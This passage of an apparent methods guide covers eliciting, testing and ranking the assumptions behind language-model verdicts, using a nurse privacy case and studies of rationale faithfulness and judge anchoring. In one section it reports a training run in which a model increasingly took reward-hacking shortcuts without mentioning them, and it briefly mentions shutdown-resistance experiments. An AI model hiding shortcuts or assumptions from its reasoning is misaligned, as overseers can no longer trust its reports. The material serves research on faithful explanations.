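These results somewhat support asking for a list instead of an essay. Free text lets a model raise something the person asking did not anticipate. But if one rationale mentions consent and another does not, the model may have assumed consent in the second run or not considered it. Fixed fields make the runs easier to compare. Three are enough for most cases: the facts the model relied on, the facts it assumed, and the facts that would change its verdict. Adding a field for anything else keeps some of the benefit of free text.

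The model should quote the facts it relies on word for word from the case. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) describes a problem that asked for a total in dollars without giving a price. When the problem also said that the seller, Jones, was born in Ohio, the model replied that it could not determine the total. When the problem instead included the invented premise that Jones sold each item for $3, the model answered $42 without comment. In other examples, models said that an invented premise came from the source passage. Exact quotations make this error easy to catch. The request should also avoid suggesting assumptions. If it says that the patient "presumably agreed", the model may well accept this and base its explanation on it.

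Assumptions are easiest to work with as separate sentences. The prompts in *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) ask for explicit and implicit assumptions as complete sentences, one per line. They also tell the model that there is always at least one. This could encourage padding in a search for gaps that affect a verdict, so it's better to allow the answer "none". The paper reports that weak checking of such assumptions makes ordinary question answering worse, which is a good reason not to paste an unchecked list back into the case.

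The request should ask the model to report its assumptions rather than forbid it to make any. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), when Claude Haiku 4.5's reference material did not cover part of a question, the model made unsupported claims about that part 71% of the time. Adding one sentence telling it to stay within the material reduced this rate to zero, and reduced Llama 3.1 8B's rate from 90% to 6%. That sentence is useful for someone who wants cautious answers, but if the verdict came from a prompt without it, adding it to the request for reasons could hide the assumption that produced the verdict.

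### Reasons before or after the verdict

If the model gives its reasons first, they can influence the verdict, so they may be more informative about it. But asking for them first can also change the verdict. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study of everyday dilemmas, moving the explanation before the verdict changed more than a fifth of verdicts.

Writing reasons first does not always make answers more accurate. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a small model, LLaMA-2-7B, on 18 tasks, one on answers alone and the other on answers preceded by rationales from GPT-3.5. The rationales raised accuracy by more than 40% on all four sets of mathematics problems but lowered it on 11 of the 18 tasks, including some closer to giving a verdict, such as classifying the topic of a news story.

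To find out why, the researchers replaced the rationales with meaningless filler of the same length. The harm disappeared, so the rationales' content had caused it, not the extra text. They also examined 100 questions that the model got wrong with rationales but right without them. The reasoning was illogical in 57% of these, merely repeated the question in 23%, and missed the point in 18%. In one case that missed the point, the rationale for a story about Sun Microsystems postponing a conference focused on the company's decisions, and the model classified the story as business instead of science and technology.

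Most of this evidence comes from training an old, small model, so the effect sizes are a poor guide to current systems. The researchers also prompted GPT-3.5 with and without rationales, and again not every task benefited. Together with the results on everyday dilemmas, this is enough evidence to treat a request for reasons as part of the format, which should stay the same between the baseline and the re-query.

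The verdict and the explanation should come from separate calls to the model. We record the verdict first, using the format of the real task, and then ask for the reasons in a follow-up message. The follow-up can't change the recorded verdict, although the model may give reasons that played no part in reaching it. We run the re-query in a fresh conversation, using the original format and leaving out the rationales. If the real task requires reasons before the verdict, the baseline and the re-query should both require them too.

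### How many samples and models

Generating one rationale takes little compute, but it shows only the assumption the model made in that run. If an assumption appears in 20% of runs, five runs will miss it about a third of the time, and 20 runs will miss it about 1% of the time. For a similar reason, *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Luna to generate five clarifications for each of 2,002 AmbigQA questions and kept the duplicates. Duplicates show how often the model fills a gap the same way, but not how often that assumption would be true.

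Extra samples are less useful when they are all alike. In their first experiment, Kilov and colleagues collected five answers from each model for each scenario, but found them similar enough to use only one. It therefore makes sense to choose rationales from both sides of the split. For the nurse, five from the yes runs and five from the no runs would be more informative than ten from the yes runs. If the ten we read contain the same assumptions, there is little need to read the other ten.

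A second model can help here too, as it can with the baseline. In Zhu and Lazar's comparison, which gave each model the same 100 dilemmas, the number of criteria a model raised that were missing from the philosophers' lists ranged from 418 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 741 for GPT-5.4. But a second model's assumptions may not explain why the first model's verdicts vary, so it is best to treat them as further candidates to test on the first model.

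### A prompt for eliciting assumptions

The following prompt goes into the same conversation as the verdict, after the verdict has been saved:

> Explain the verdict you just gave without changing it. Use the headings below, with one item per line, and write "none" where you have nothing to add.
>
> **Facts relied on:** Quote the exact words of the case that support the verdict.
>
> **Facts assumed:** List anything the verdict assumes that the case does not state, including what you took any unclear word or rule to mean.
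>
> **Facts that would change the verdict:** List possible facts consistent with the case, and give the verdict that would follow from each.
>
> **Anything else:** Add any other reason that mattered.

Two runs of the nurse's case might produce answers like these:

| Field | Run that answered yes | Run that answered no |
|---|---|---|
| Facts relied on | "shows a patient's record to one of the patient's relatives" | "shows a patient's record to one of the patient's relatives" |
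| Facts assumed | The patient had agreed | The patient had not agreed |
| Facts that would change the verdict | The patient had asked the staff to keep her record private: not acceptable | The patient had asked the nurse to show the record to this relative: acceptable |
| Anything else | None | None |

The model quotes the same words in both runs but makes opposite assumptions about consent, so consent is an obvious candidate for clarification. The third field is most useful when every run gives the same verdict, because even if the model always assumed that the patient agreed, it might still list her refusal as a fact that would change the verdict.

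## Checking that the stated reasons drive the verdict

In the nurse's case, the rationales for yes and for no relied on opposite assumptions about consent, which suggests that consent caused the split. But the model explained each verdict only after giving it. It could have reached its verdicts for some other reason and then named consent because people usually discuss medical privacy in terms of consent. If so, finding out whether the patient agreed may not make the verdicts any more consistent.

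The objection is that a rationale can be convincing without being faithful to what produced the verdict. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) cites a 2023 study in which people found models' self-explanations very convincing, but how convincing the explanations were did not correlate with how well they helped people predict the models' answers to similar questions.

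However, we can learn from a rationale without trusting it. If it suggests that the verdict depends on consent, for example, we can test that hypothesis by changing the case. If the rationale was an afterthought, the test will often show that, and we will only have run some extra queries.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested hypotheses about models in this way. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a function that generates random numbers, giving the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses, such as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. One possible cause was a parameter named "max" that was not really the maximum. The researchers tested this without relying on the model's own account of its mistake. When they renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" and left the arithmetic alone, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

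### Changing one fact

In the nurse example, the rationales imply that the model will answer yes if the patient agreed and no if she did not. To test this, we run two versions of the description 20 times each, one with "The patient had agreed to this" added and the other with "The patient had not agreed to this". Everything else stays the same as in the baseline. The table shows some possible results, given that the original description got 11 yes answers out of 20.

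| Yes answers if she agreed | Yes answers if she did not | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | The verdict depends on consent, as the rationales imply |
| 12 | 10 | Consent makes little difference |
| 20 | 11 | Consent is enough for a yes, but about half the runs find another reason for one |
| 4 | 16 | The added sentences suggest something unintended, and need rewriting |

The two sentences should differ only in the fact we are testing. "The patient had begged the nurse not to" also implies that the patient was upset, which might itself change the verdict. Karvonen and colleagues filtered out edits that changed several things at once before using their results for evaluation.

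With 20 runs per version and verdicts close to evenly split, chance alone can produce a difference of about 30 percentage points, or six answers, so small differences mean little. Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as changing a behaviour if it moved the rate by at least 50 points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by at most 15. They excluded results in between. By that standard, 20 against 0 is a clear change, but you would need more runs to interpret 14 against 8. These experiments are also easy to automate. In their system, another model, typically Claude Opus 4.6, devised and ran 5 to 15 of them for each behaviour, at a cost of roughly $1 to $2.

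Even a clear result would show only that consent can decide the verdict, not that assumptions about consent produced the original split. The split might have come from whether the model assumed the relative was a carer or a curious cousin. Stating that the patient refused could still produce 20 no answers, because a refusal is a strong reason either way. We could check this rival explanation by stating who the relative was and leaving consent out. The check matters most to someone who wants to know why a model acted as it did, as in experiments where models resist being shut down. Someone who only wants a reliable verdict on the nurse has less need of it, since stating the truth about consent settles the case whichever explanation is right.

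The earlier rationales should stay out of the new conversations, because they can influence the verdict. In *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, Zhang and Wu (2026) gave a model some evidence, a proposed answer and a rationale, and asked whether the evidence supported the answer. When they put a factual error into the rationale and changed nothing else, the judgement changed in 10% to 22% of cases, compared with at most 2.5% when they only reworded the rationale. When they told the model to check the rationale, errors changed the judgement in 34% to 55% of cases. If a rationale that assumes consent were still in the conversation, we couldn't tell whether the model was responding to the new sentence in the case or to the old rationale.

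### When the verdict does not move

If about half the answers are yes both when the patient agreed and when the patient refused, the simplest explanation is that consent didn't affect the verdict, even though the model gave it as a reason. There is then no point in phoning the ward to ask whether the patient consented, so it makes sense to test the next assumption on the list instead.

Two other explanations are worth ruling out first. The model may have overlooked the added sentence, especially in a long case. Asking it in a separate conversation whether the patient had agreed will show whether it can find the fact. The sentence may also be too vague for the rule in question. If the hospital's policy requires written consent, "had agreed" doesn't establish that the patient consented in writing.

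A verdict can also have two causes, each sufficient on its own. Suppose the model objects both because the patient had not agreed and because the nurse was not involved in her care. Stating that the patient agreed removes only one objection, so the answer may still be no even though the rationale was accurate. To test for this, one can change each fact separately and then both together. If the verdict changes only when both facts do, both are relevant.

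Finally, a unanimous verdict can move in only one direction. If all 20 runs on the original case had returned yes, stating that the patient agreed could not raise the number of yes verdicts. Only the version in which she refused would test whether the model had been relying on her agreement.

### Influences that the rationale leaves out

A cause that no rationale mentions is harder to check for, because we can only change facts that someone has thought of. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma about a car that would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight and explained that, with equal numbers on each side, it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model swerved, although its stated principle implied that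 the swap should make no difference. Each model answered each version only once, so chance could explain a single reversal, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

We can look for influences that the rationales don't mention by changing features that ought not to matter. When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva moved the same instructions from one message to another, more than a fifth of verdicts flipped. A model is unlikely to give the position of its instructions as a reason for blaming someone.

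Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, applied the idea to judge models. Five small judges, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, compared two summaries of the same document. In most of the experiments, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so there was no real difference in content to find. The researchers then varied the labels that said where each summary came from, a language model or an older program that extracts sentences. There were five conditions:

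- no labels;
- labels treated as correct;
- the same labels swapped;
- a badge that looked credible but carried no information;
- swapped labels, followed after the verdict by the correct ones.

The researchers measured anchoring, the influence of the labels, separately in the verdicts and the explanations. For verdicts, they compared each condition with the one without labels and calculated what share of the movement went towards the summary that the label favoured. If a label raises that summary's share of verdicts by 6 percentage points and the share of ties by 2, the anchoring score is 6 divided by 8, or 0.75. A small shift can produce a high score because the score measures only the direction of the movement. For explanations, the researchers looked only at cases where the verdict stayed the same, and measured how much the text changed and whether its language moved towards the label.

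When the judges gave a verdict and a short explanation, their anchoring score was 1.00 with correct labels but about zero with swapped ones. They were not just following the labels, since swapping them should then have pulled the verdicts the other way. After seeing the swapped labels and then the correct ones, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts, even though the texts were the same. These percentages include changes in any direction, and some changes may have come from being asked again rather than from the labels.

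When the verdict stayed the same, explanations still differed by about 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unrelated texts already correspond to 0.5 on this scale, so these surprisingly high figures may reflect the measure more than the judges. The shift towards the label's language scored about 0.43 for Mistral 7B and 0.25 to 0.35 for Llama 3.1 8B, but at most 0.10 for the other three models. In Mistral and Llama, the meaningless badge had about as much effect as a real label. This is good evidence that some judges adapt their reasons to irrelevant cues even when the verdict does not change.

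The researchers tried two remedies. In structured reasoning, they told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. In Proof-Before-Preference, they told it to write notes on each criterion with supporting quotations, then give scores using only those notes, which it could no longer change, and finally reach a verdict.

| Result | Direct verdict | Structured reasoning | Proof-Before-Preference |
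|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised equal summaries as a tie, without labels | about 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Changed the verdict after seeing correct labels | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Anchoring score when one summary had redundant padding | 0.35–0.70 | 0.90–0.97 | 0.00–0.18 |
| Explanations that echoed the padding, for example by praising detail | 30–55% | 48–70% | 15–26% |

Structured reasoning helped the judges recognise ties, but it made them more susceptible to padding and to a confident tone than they were with no remedy. A list of criteria may let the judge justify a preference it already has, for instance by counting extra length as completeness.

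Proof-Before-Preference did much better, but its judges also called more ties, which leaves fewer preferences for a label to influence. A tie is the right verdict for equal summaries, but calling more ties could hide real differences elsewhere. The study covered only summaries and small models, and reported no confidence intervals. Tapwal and colleagues also note that stable explanations are necessary for faithfulness but do not prove it. Collecting quotations before the verdict still looks worthwhile for a judge that will grade thousands of items. This step has to be part of the task from the baseline onwards, because quotations supplied after the verdict cannot protect it from a misleading cue.

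### Right verdicts with the wrong reasons

Trusting a model's reasons because its verdict is known to be correct is risky, as *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) shows. The researchers gave models sets of rules and facts in Prolog, a programming language based on logic, and asked whether a conclusion followed. Each set came with one conclusion that followed and another that did not, because the researchers had altered a single necessary fact. A correct explanation of a "no" would therefore name that fact as missing. The longest problems needed a chain of 22 steps and ran to about 62,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

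On these longest problems, GPT-5.5 correctly answered "no" 84 times, but it named the planted missing fact in only 34 of those cases. In another 21 it said facts were missing that the rules did establish, in 15 its argument was vague or incomplete, and in 14 it gave no reasoning. OpenAI provides only a summary of this model's reasoning, so the right fact may appear more often in the full version. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's complete traces were available, yet it named the right fact in only 11% of its 91 correct "no" answers. A language model classified the reasons, so the counts are approximate.

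But DeepSeek's correct answers show little skill, because it also wrongly answered no for 97 of the 100 conclusions that did follow. Comparing the two sets of problems works much like the single-fact test, because the fact that should have decided the verdict was present in one set and missing from the other. The model nearly always answered no in both sets.

Al-Negheimish and colleagues describe such reasoning as unfaithful. But a model may call a fact missing because it failed to find it in a long document. The claim is then false, but the rationale still reflects what produced the verdict. In either case, someone who relied on the rationale would look for a fact that the case already contains, so it's best to search the case before asking anyone for missing information. This matters mainly for long files, such as a complaint with a full policy attached, since the models were nearly perfect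 on the shortest problems.

### How well explanations predict behaviour

Despite their example of the swerving car, Mayne and colleagues make a positive case for models' explanations. They tested whether explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases, as a faithful explanation should. In one task, a model judged from a short profile whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. A second model then predicted what the first would say about another patient, who differed in one or two features. It did this once without the explanation and once with it. The 7,000 pairs of cases also covered topics such as income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas.

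If A₀ is the accuracy of the predictions without the explanation and A₁ the accuracy with it, the researchers' measure is

gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

For example, if accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the explanation has removed 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. Across models, the actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, or about 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. The explanations therefore contained information about how the models decide, although most of the errors remained. Using reasoning traces instead of explanations written for the user led to the same conclusion.

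Explanations from other models that had given the same answer helped less than the model's own, even when those models were stronger. This is a good reason to ask for assumptions from the model that gave the verdict rather than from a more capable one.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five models making predictions got the answer wrong after reading them. The rate was about 7% for the leading models. In the income task, changes in education and occupation were linked to more misleading explanations, while changes in sex, race and age were not, which counts against the idea that models were hiding social bias. The researchers suggest that models mostly struggle to describe how they use the features that matter most to the task.

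It is less clear how well explanations work for stranger behaviour. Mayne and colleagues mostly used short profiles with a handful of features. Karvonen and colleagues looked for unexpected behaviours, whose causes included parameter names and odd phrasing, which a model may be less likely to report. The nurse's case seems closer to the short profiles because it has few facts and familiar rules, but neither study tested a case quite like it.

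Karvonen and colleagues tried three tools that interpret a model's internal activity, and none made it easier to predict which edits would change the model's behaviour. When we can request a verdict again, it is simpler to run the edited case and see directly whether the verdict changes.

### Training can hide the assumptions

Rationales are useful for diagnosis only if the model tends to write down the assumptions it makes, and training can weaken that tendency. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a small training run that acted directly on the model's written reasoning, and looked at how often the model mentioned taking shortcuts, which are ways of scoring well without doing the task properly. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the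 start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, so the model did not appear to be taking fewer shortcuts. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed about as frequent throughout, so pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop. The original run was small and did not contribute to any released model, and the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

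If a company trains a judge model to write rationales that reviewers like, and reviewers mark down sentences such as "I assumed that the patient had agreed", the model could learn to omit the sentence while still making the assumption. Developers who want to use rationales for diagnosis should therefore avoid training the model to make them look good. People who only write prompts face a milder version of this risk if they keep rewording their request for reasons until the answers look sensible.

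Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a particular edit would change the models' own behaviour. They checked each prediction by running the edit and rewarded accuracy, so a reassuring but false answer received no reward. The models' predictions also improved on kinds of prompts not used in training. Training models to write open-ended explanations had weaker, mixed results.

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) takes a related approach, in which the model learns that someone will use its reasoning to predict its answers to changed versions of the question. Karvonen and colleagues report that this method gained 35 percentage points when the prompt contained a planted hint, but only 2 points on more general questions. A model can therefore become much better at reporting that it used a planted hint and still leave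 out what it assumed about the patient, so its rationales still need the single-fact test.

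## Selecting the ambiguities that could change the verdict

The single-fact test takes 40 runs for each assumption, 20 for each version of the case. Ten rationales with four assumptions each would need 1,600 runs, and many of these would test assumptions that repeat one another or could never change the verdict. It takes fewer runs to shorten the list first, by merging duplicates, comparing the rationales for yes with those for no, and ranking the remaining assumptions by their effect on the verdict.

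### From rationales to questions

If the rationales came from a prompt with fixed fields, extracting the assumptions is mostly copying. Free text and reasoning traces take more work because assumptions often sit in subordinate clauses, such as "since she had agreed". *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes prompts for extracting claims from traces of models solving puzzles. After a first draft of the list, one prompt adds any claims the draft missed, and another removes every claim that no sentence in the trace contains. The removal step is important here because a model that extracts assumptions can add some of its own, and an invented one such as "the nurse meant well" would look like part of the original reasoning.

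Several rationales will state the same assumption in different words. An entailment model, which estimates whether one sentence implies another, can find these duplicates. Rao and colleagues used one to remove repetitive contexts from their data, and counted two contexts as duplicates only if each implied the other. This rule keeps "the patient had agreed" separate from "the patient had agreed in writing", because the second implies the first but not the reverse. A rule that accepts implication in one direction would merge them, which would be a mistake if the hospital's policy requires written consent.

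It helps to rewrite each assumption as a question and list the competing answers under it, because a duplicate filter won't merge "the patient had agreed" with "the patient had not agreed", even though both answer the same question. Pyatkin and colleagues did this on a large scale to build training data for ClarifyDelphi, their system for asking about moral situations. They had GPT-3 write the question answered by each of the strengtheners and weakeners that Rudinger and colleagues had collected. For the claim that your kids should be your number one priority, the weakener that they are adults and the strengthener that they are toddlers both led to "What are your kids' ages?" For 53% of situations, at least one question came from both a strengthener and a weakener. Such questions are good candidates because the answer could move the verdict either way.

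With hundreds of rationales, a shared inventory of reasoning steps makes counting easier. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) summarises each of 1,741 reasoning traces in two to six steps, builds an inventory of steps from the traces, and then uses it to label every trace. Because the categories come from the traces, the inventory can include kinds of reasoning the researchers didn't expect.

We can then count how often each answer appears on each side. Five rationales for yes and five for no in the nurse's case might give this tally:

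| Question | Rationales for yes | Rationales for no |
|---|---|---|
| Had the patient agreed? | 5 assumed that she had | 5 assumed that she had not |
| Did the relative help to care for her? | 2 assumed so | 1 assumed not |
| Could the patient make her own decisions? | 4 assumed that she could | 4 assumed that she could |
| What day of the week was it? | 1 assumed a visiting day | None mentioned it |

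Consent is still the obvious first candidate. The patient's ability to decide can't explain the split, since both sides assumed the same thing, but it should stay on the list. If she was unconscious, the rules on consent work differently, and the eight rationales that assumed she could decide were wrong about that. The day of the week appears on only one side, but a single mention is weak evidence. The tally only finds candidates, and each still needs the single-fact test. The same kind of tally can find the rubric clauses on which judge models disagree.

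### How ClarifyDelphi ranks questions

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) mentions earlier work that ranked clarifying questions about posts on StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, by how informative their likely answers might be. Pyatkin and colleagues adapted the StackExchange approach to moral judgement by asking how much the verdict would differ between the possible answers to a question. When someone offers coffee, for example, it matters whether the recipient is a colleague or a toddler, so "Who did you offer it to?" is a better question than "When did you offer it?"

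The verdicts came from Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million examples of people's everyday moral judgements. Given a short description, Delphi assigns probabilities to three verdicts: bad, ok and good. ClarifyDelphi learned to ask questions by reinforcement learning, which means that it tried out questions and received a higher reward for better ones. Each attempt went as follows:

1. The question model reads a situation and writes a question.
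2. A second model imagines two answers, one that weakens the default verdict and one that strengthens it.
3. A filter discards answers that contradict the situation or add nothing to it.
4. Another model merges each answer with the situation into one natural sentence. "Refraining from doing something bad", for instance, becomes "refraining from doing something bad when you're angry".
5. Delphi judges both new sentences, and the reward is the difference between its two sets of probabilities.

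The measure of difference is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P is the set of probabilities after the weakening answer, Q is the set after the strengthening answer, and M is their average, then

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½ [H(P) + H(Q)]

where H is the entropy. In words, it is the entropy of the two sets of verdicts pooled together, minus the average entropy within each set. The divergence is zero if the answer makes no difference. It reaches its maximum of 1 bit if one answer always leads to one verdict and the other answer always leads to a different one.

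Suppose the nurse's case gets 19 yes answers out of 20 (95%) when we add that the patient consented, and 1 out of 20 (5%) when we add that the patient refused. The pooled share of yes answers is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each version has an entropy of 0.286 bits, so the divergence is 1 − 0.286, or about 0.71 bits. Suppose we instead add a day of the week, and the case gets 60% yes answers for Sunday and 50% for Monday. The pooled share is 55%, with an entropy of 0.993 bits, and the average entropy of the two versions is 0.985 bits. The divergence is about 0.007 bits, roughly a hundredth of the figure for consent.

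Even that small figure is probably noise. If a fact had no effect on an evenly split case, 20 runs per version would still produce a divergence of about 0.02 bits on average, and more than about 0.07 bits one time in 20. So consent goes to the top of the list and the day of the week comes off. The divergence also doesn't reflect the order of the verdicts. For a judge model that gives scores from 1 to 5, a change from 3 to 4 counts as much as a change from 1 to 5, so the average scores are worth comparing too.

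### Training data and human evaluation

To give the question model a starting point, Pyatkin and colleagues showed 6,425 situations to five people each. They asked the annotators to imagine that a colleague wanted advice, and to write the question that would most help them judge the situation. More than one person wrote exactly the same question for only 10% of situations, although the questions often had a similar purpose. For "tipping people decently", three of the five asked in some way about the quality of the service. The researchers trained the model that generated hypothetical answers mainly on about 77,000 of the examples whose questions GPT-3 had generated.

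The researchers then tested the system on 500 new situations. People first judged whether a situation was generally ok. They then read a question about it and said whether they could think of one answer that would support their judgement and another that would reverse it. The table gives the share of questions for which they could think of both, along with two measures based on Delphi's own verdicts.

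| How the question was chosen | People could think of answers both ways | Average divergence | Answers that flipped Delphi's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClarifyDelphi | 44% | 0.191 | 25% |
| Always a "why" question | 37% | 0.159 | 22% |
| Most divergent of several candidates | 35% | 0.259 | 33% |
| Same model without reinforcement learning | 34% | 0.144 | 21% |
| Most relevant according to a classifier | 33% | 0.138 | 21% |

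The method in the third row is closest to the ranking described here. A model wrote candidate questions with 14 different opening words, and the system kept the one with the highest divergence. This method scored best on divergence, which it selected for, but people found its questions less useful than ClarifyDelphi's. Pyatkin and colleagues take this as a sign that Delphi's probabilities are not always reliable. Selection probably adds to the problem, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be an overestimate. It is sensible to rank the candidates with a few runs each and then retest the top ones with fresh runs.

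The evaluation measured whether people could imagine an answer that would change their minds, not whether real answers led to better verdicts. Most of the people who wrote the questions and the underlying moral judgements were in the United States, so the questions may miss facts that matter elsewhere. Delphi and the question model are very small by current standards. But the ranking needs only a model that gives verdicts, so we can replace Delphi with the model whose verdicts we want to clarify.

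"Why" questions did well without any ranking, probably because motives matter a great deal to moral verdicts. So in the nurse's case, "Why did she show the relative the record?" belongs on the list even if no rationale mentions her reasons. When the researchers let the system ask several questions in a row, the first two generally captured the most important missing context, so two or three questions may be enough for a short description.

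### Generating contexts that shift the verdict

Besides drawing candidates from rationales, we can ask a model directly for circumstances that would make the act more or less acceptable. Rao and colleagues built a collection of such contexts, each with a rationale. They started with everyday actions and had GPT-3 write two contexts that made each action more acceptable and two that made it less so. Setting a fire, for example, is more acceptable at a barbecue and less acceptable as revenge.

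People judged only about half of GPT-3's contexts valid, so the researchers trained a second model, a critic, to imitate human ratings and discard the bad ones. This reduced 212,000 examples to 85,000, which they used to train a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model. The smaller model then wrote ten contexts in each direction for new actions. The critic and the duplicate filter removed the weak and repetitive ones, and the smaller model trained on the rest. After two rounds, the final collection had 578,000 contexts for 115,000 actions. People rated 85.9% of a sample of the contexts valid, and 98.5% of the rationales.

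The final model also did better than GPT-3, its original teacher. People judged 71% of its first-choice contexts valid, compared with 56% of GPT-3's. It also beat GPT-4, by 86% to 77%, but in that comparison the critic rated the contexts, and the model had trained on examples that the same critic selected. A model can write a plausible context that doesn't shift the verdict, so generated candidates need the same test as any other.

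Rao and colleagues also wanted contexts that combine several facts, such as setting a fire "when you're camping in a field of dry grass". The camping on its own would make the fire more acceptable, but the dry grass reverses that. A ranking made by changing one fact at a time can miss such combinations, so related facts near the top of the list, such as whether the patient agreed and whether she was able to decide, also need to be tested together.

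A fact can have a large effect on the verdict even if it shouldn't matter. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports tests of 22 models on moral dilemmas with added context about the consequences, the emotional impact, or how close the people involved were to each other. Nearly all the models changed their verdicts significantly. Such factors affect people's verdicts too, but a hospital's privacy rules may give no weight to how upset a relative was. If a sentence about the relative's tears changes the verdict on the nurse as much as consent does, ranking by divergence alone would put both at the top, so someone still has to check each candidate against the rule. A fact that changes the verdict but has no bearing on the rule points to a fault in the judge, and adding it to the case would only make that fault harder to see.

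### How likely each answer is

The divergence also gives the two answers equal weight. If 95% of patients in such cases had consented, weighting the two versions accordingly would reduce the divergence from 0.71 to about 0.17 bits. Consent would still rank far above the day of the week, but perhaps below a question with a smaller effect and a less predictable answer.

*Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses this uncertainty about the answer to choose which inputs deserve a clarifying question. In its method, INTENT-SIM, a model writes one question for each input and then plays the user, answering it ten times. An entailment model groups answers together if either one implies the other. The real user is then asked about the inputs whose answer groups have the highest entropy. When the input asked how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has, the model asked whether the user meant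 awards won or nominations. Of the simulated answers, 80% chose awards won and 20% chose nominations, an entropy of 0.72 bits.

Zhang and Choi tested INTENT-SIM on factual questions, translation and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), using GPT-3 and two LLaMA-2 models. They allowed clarification for only 10% of the inputs and measured the resulting gain as a share of the gain from clarifying all of them. Choosing inputs at random would capture 10% of that gain. INTENT-SIM captured between 6% and 24% across six combinations of task and model, averaging about 14%.

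That is a modest improvement. In the abstract of an earlier version, Zhang and Choi (2023) said that the method doubled the gain from random selection, but it did so in only one of the six combinations, and the 2025 abstract omits the claim. A simpler method, taking the entropy of the model's answers to the original input, captured about 13% on average. If you have already measured the entropy of the verdicts as a baseline, INTENT-SIM therefore adds little when choosing which cases to work on. The tests also used ideal clarifications, written by a system that had access to the possible interpretations, so the gains with ordinary questions could be smaller.

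INTENT-SIM would be a poor way to choose between questions about the same case. If the hospital has ten wards and the simulated answers name each of them once, the question about the ward has an entropy of 3.3 bits, while a question about consent with two equally common answers has 1 bit. The ward question would rank first even though its answer makes no difference to the verdict.

Newer methods avoid this by estimating how much an answer would improve the final result. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes one called REVOIR. A model lists several things the user might mean and weights them by plausibility. For each possible question, it simulates the answers, updates the weights, and estimates how good its response would then be. It asks the question only if the expected result, minus a penalty for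 asking, is better than if it responded immediately.

Suppose the nurse's act was acceptable if the patient agreed and unacceptable if she did not. If both are equally likely, a verdict given without asking is right half the time. Phoning the ward to find out raises this to 100%, a gain of 50 percentage points. If 95% of patients in such cases agree, a verdict of acceptable is already right 95% of the time, and the call adds only 5 points. Whether 5 points justify a phone call depends on the stakes, and in a formal complaint against the nurse they probably would. The question about the ward adds nothing, however unpredictable the answer, because the answer would not change the verdict.

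On ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR was about as accurate as methods based on entropy or information gain, but with GPT-5.4-mini those methods asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. On simulated cooking tasks in which the user had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues did not test INTENT-SIM, but the entropy methods they tested share its weakness. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) includes several other current methods that weigh how informative a question is for the decision against the burden of asking it.

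REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question whose answer shows what to ask next. For instance, learning that the patient was unconscious might not settle the nurse's case, but we would then know to ask who was entitled to decide for her.

All these methods also rely on simulated answers. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) reports that when an ordinary language model played the user, the tested agent's accuracy varied considerably with the choice of that model. The simulated user often gave away hints or solved part of the task. Simulated answers are a reasonable way to find out which answers are possible, but if eight out of ten simulated patients give the same answer, that is not evidence that 80% of real patients would. If the hospital has records of similar cases, they are a better source for the weights.

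### What the list leaves out

Ranking can only order the questions on the list, and the list leaves out any fact that no rationale mentions. An obvious remedy is to ask a model what the rationales have missed. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) found that how well this works depends heavily on the request. They had a model write a careful chain of reasoning for each of 400 moral scenarios, which combined an image with a short text. They then introduced errors into some of the chains. To create an omission, they deleted a sentence on which the verdict depended and smoothed over the gap. For the other errors, they inserted a contradiction or an invented detail.

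The researchers tried three prompts for a judge model. The first asked only whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The second defined the three types of error, and the third also told the judge to check for a missing premise that the verdict needed.

| Prompt | Omissions caught | Contradictions caught | Inventions caught | False alarms on sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
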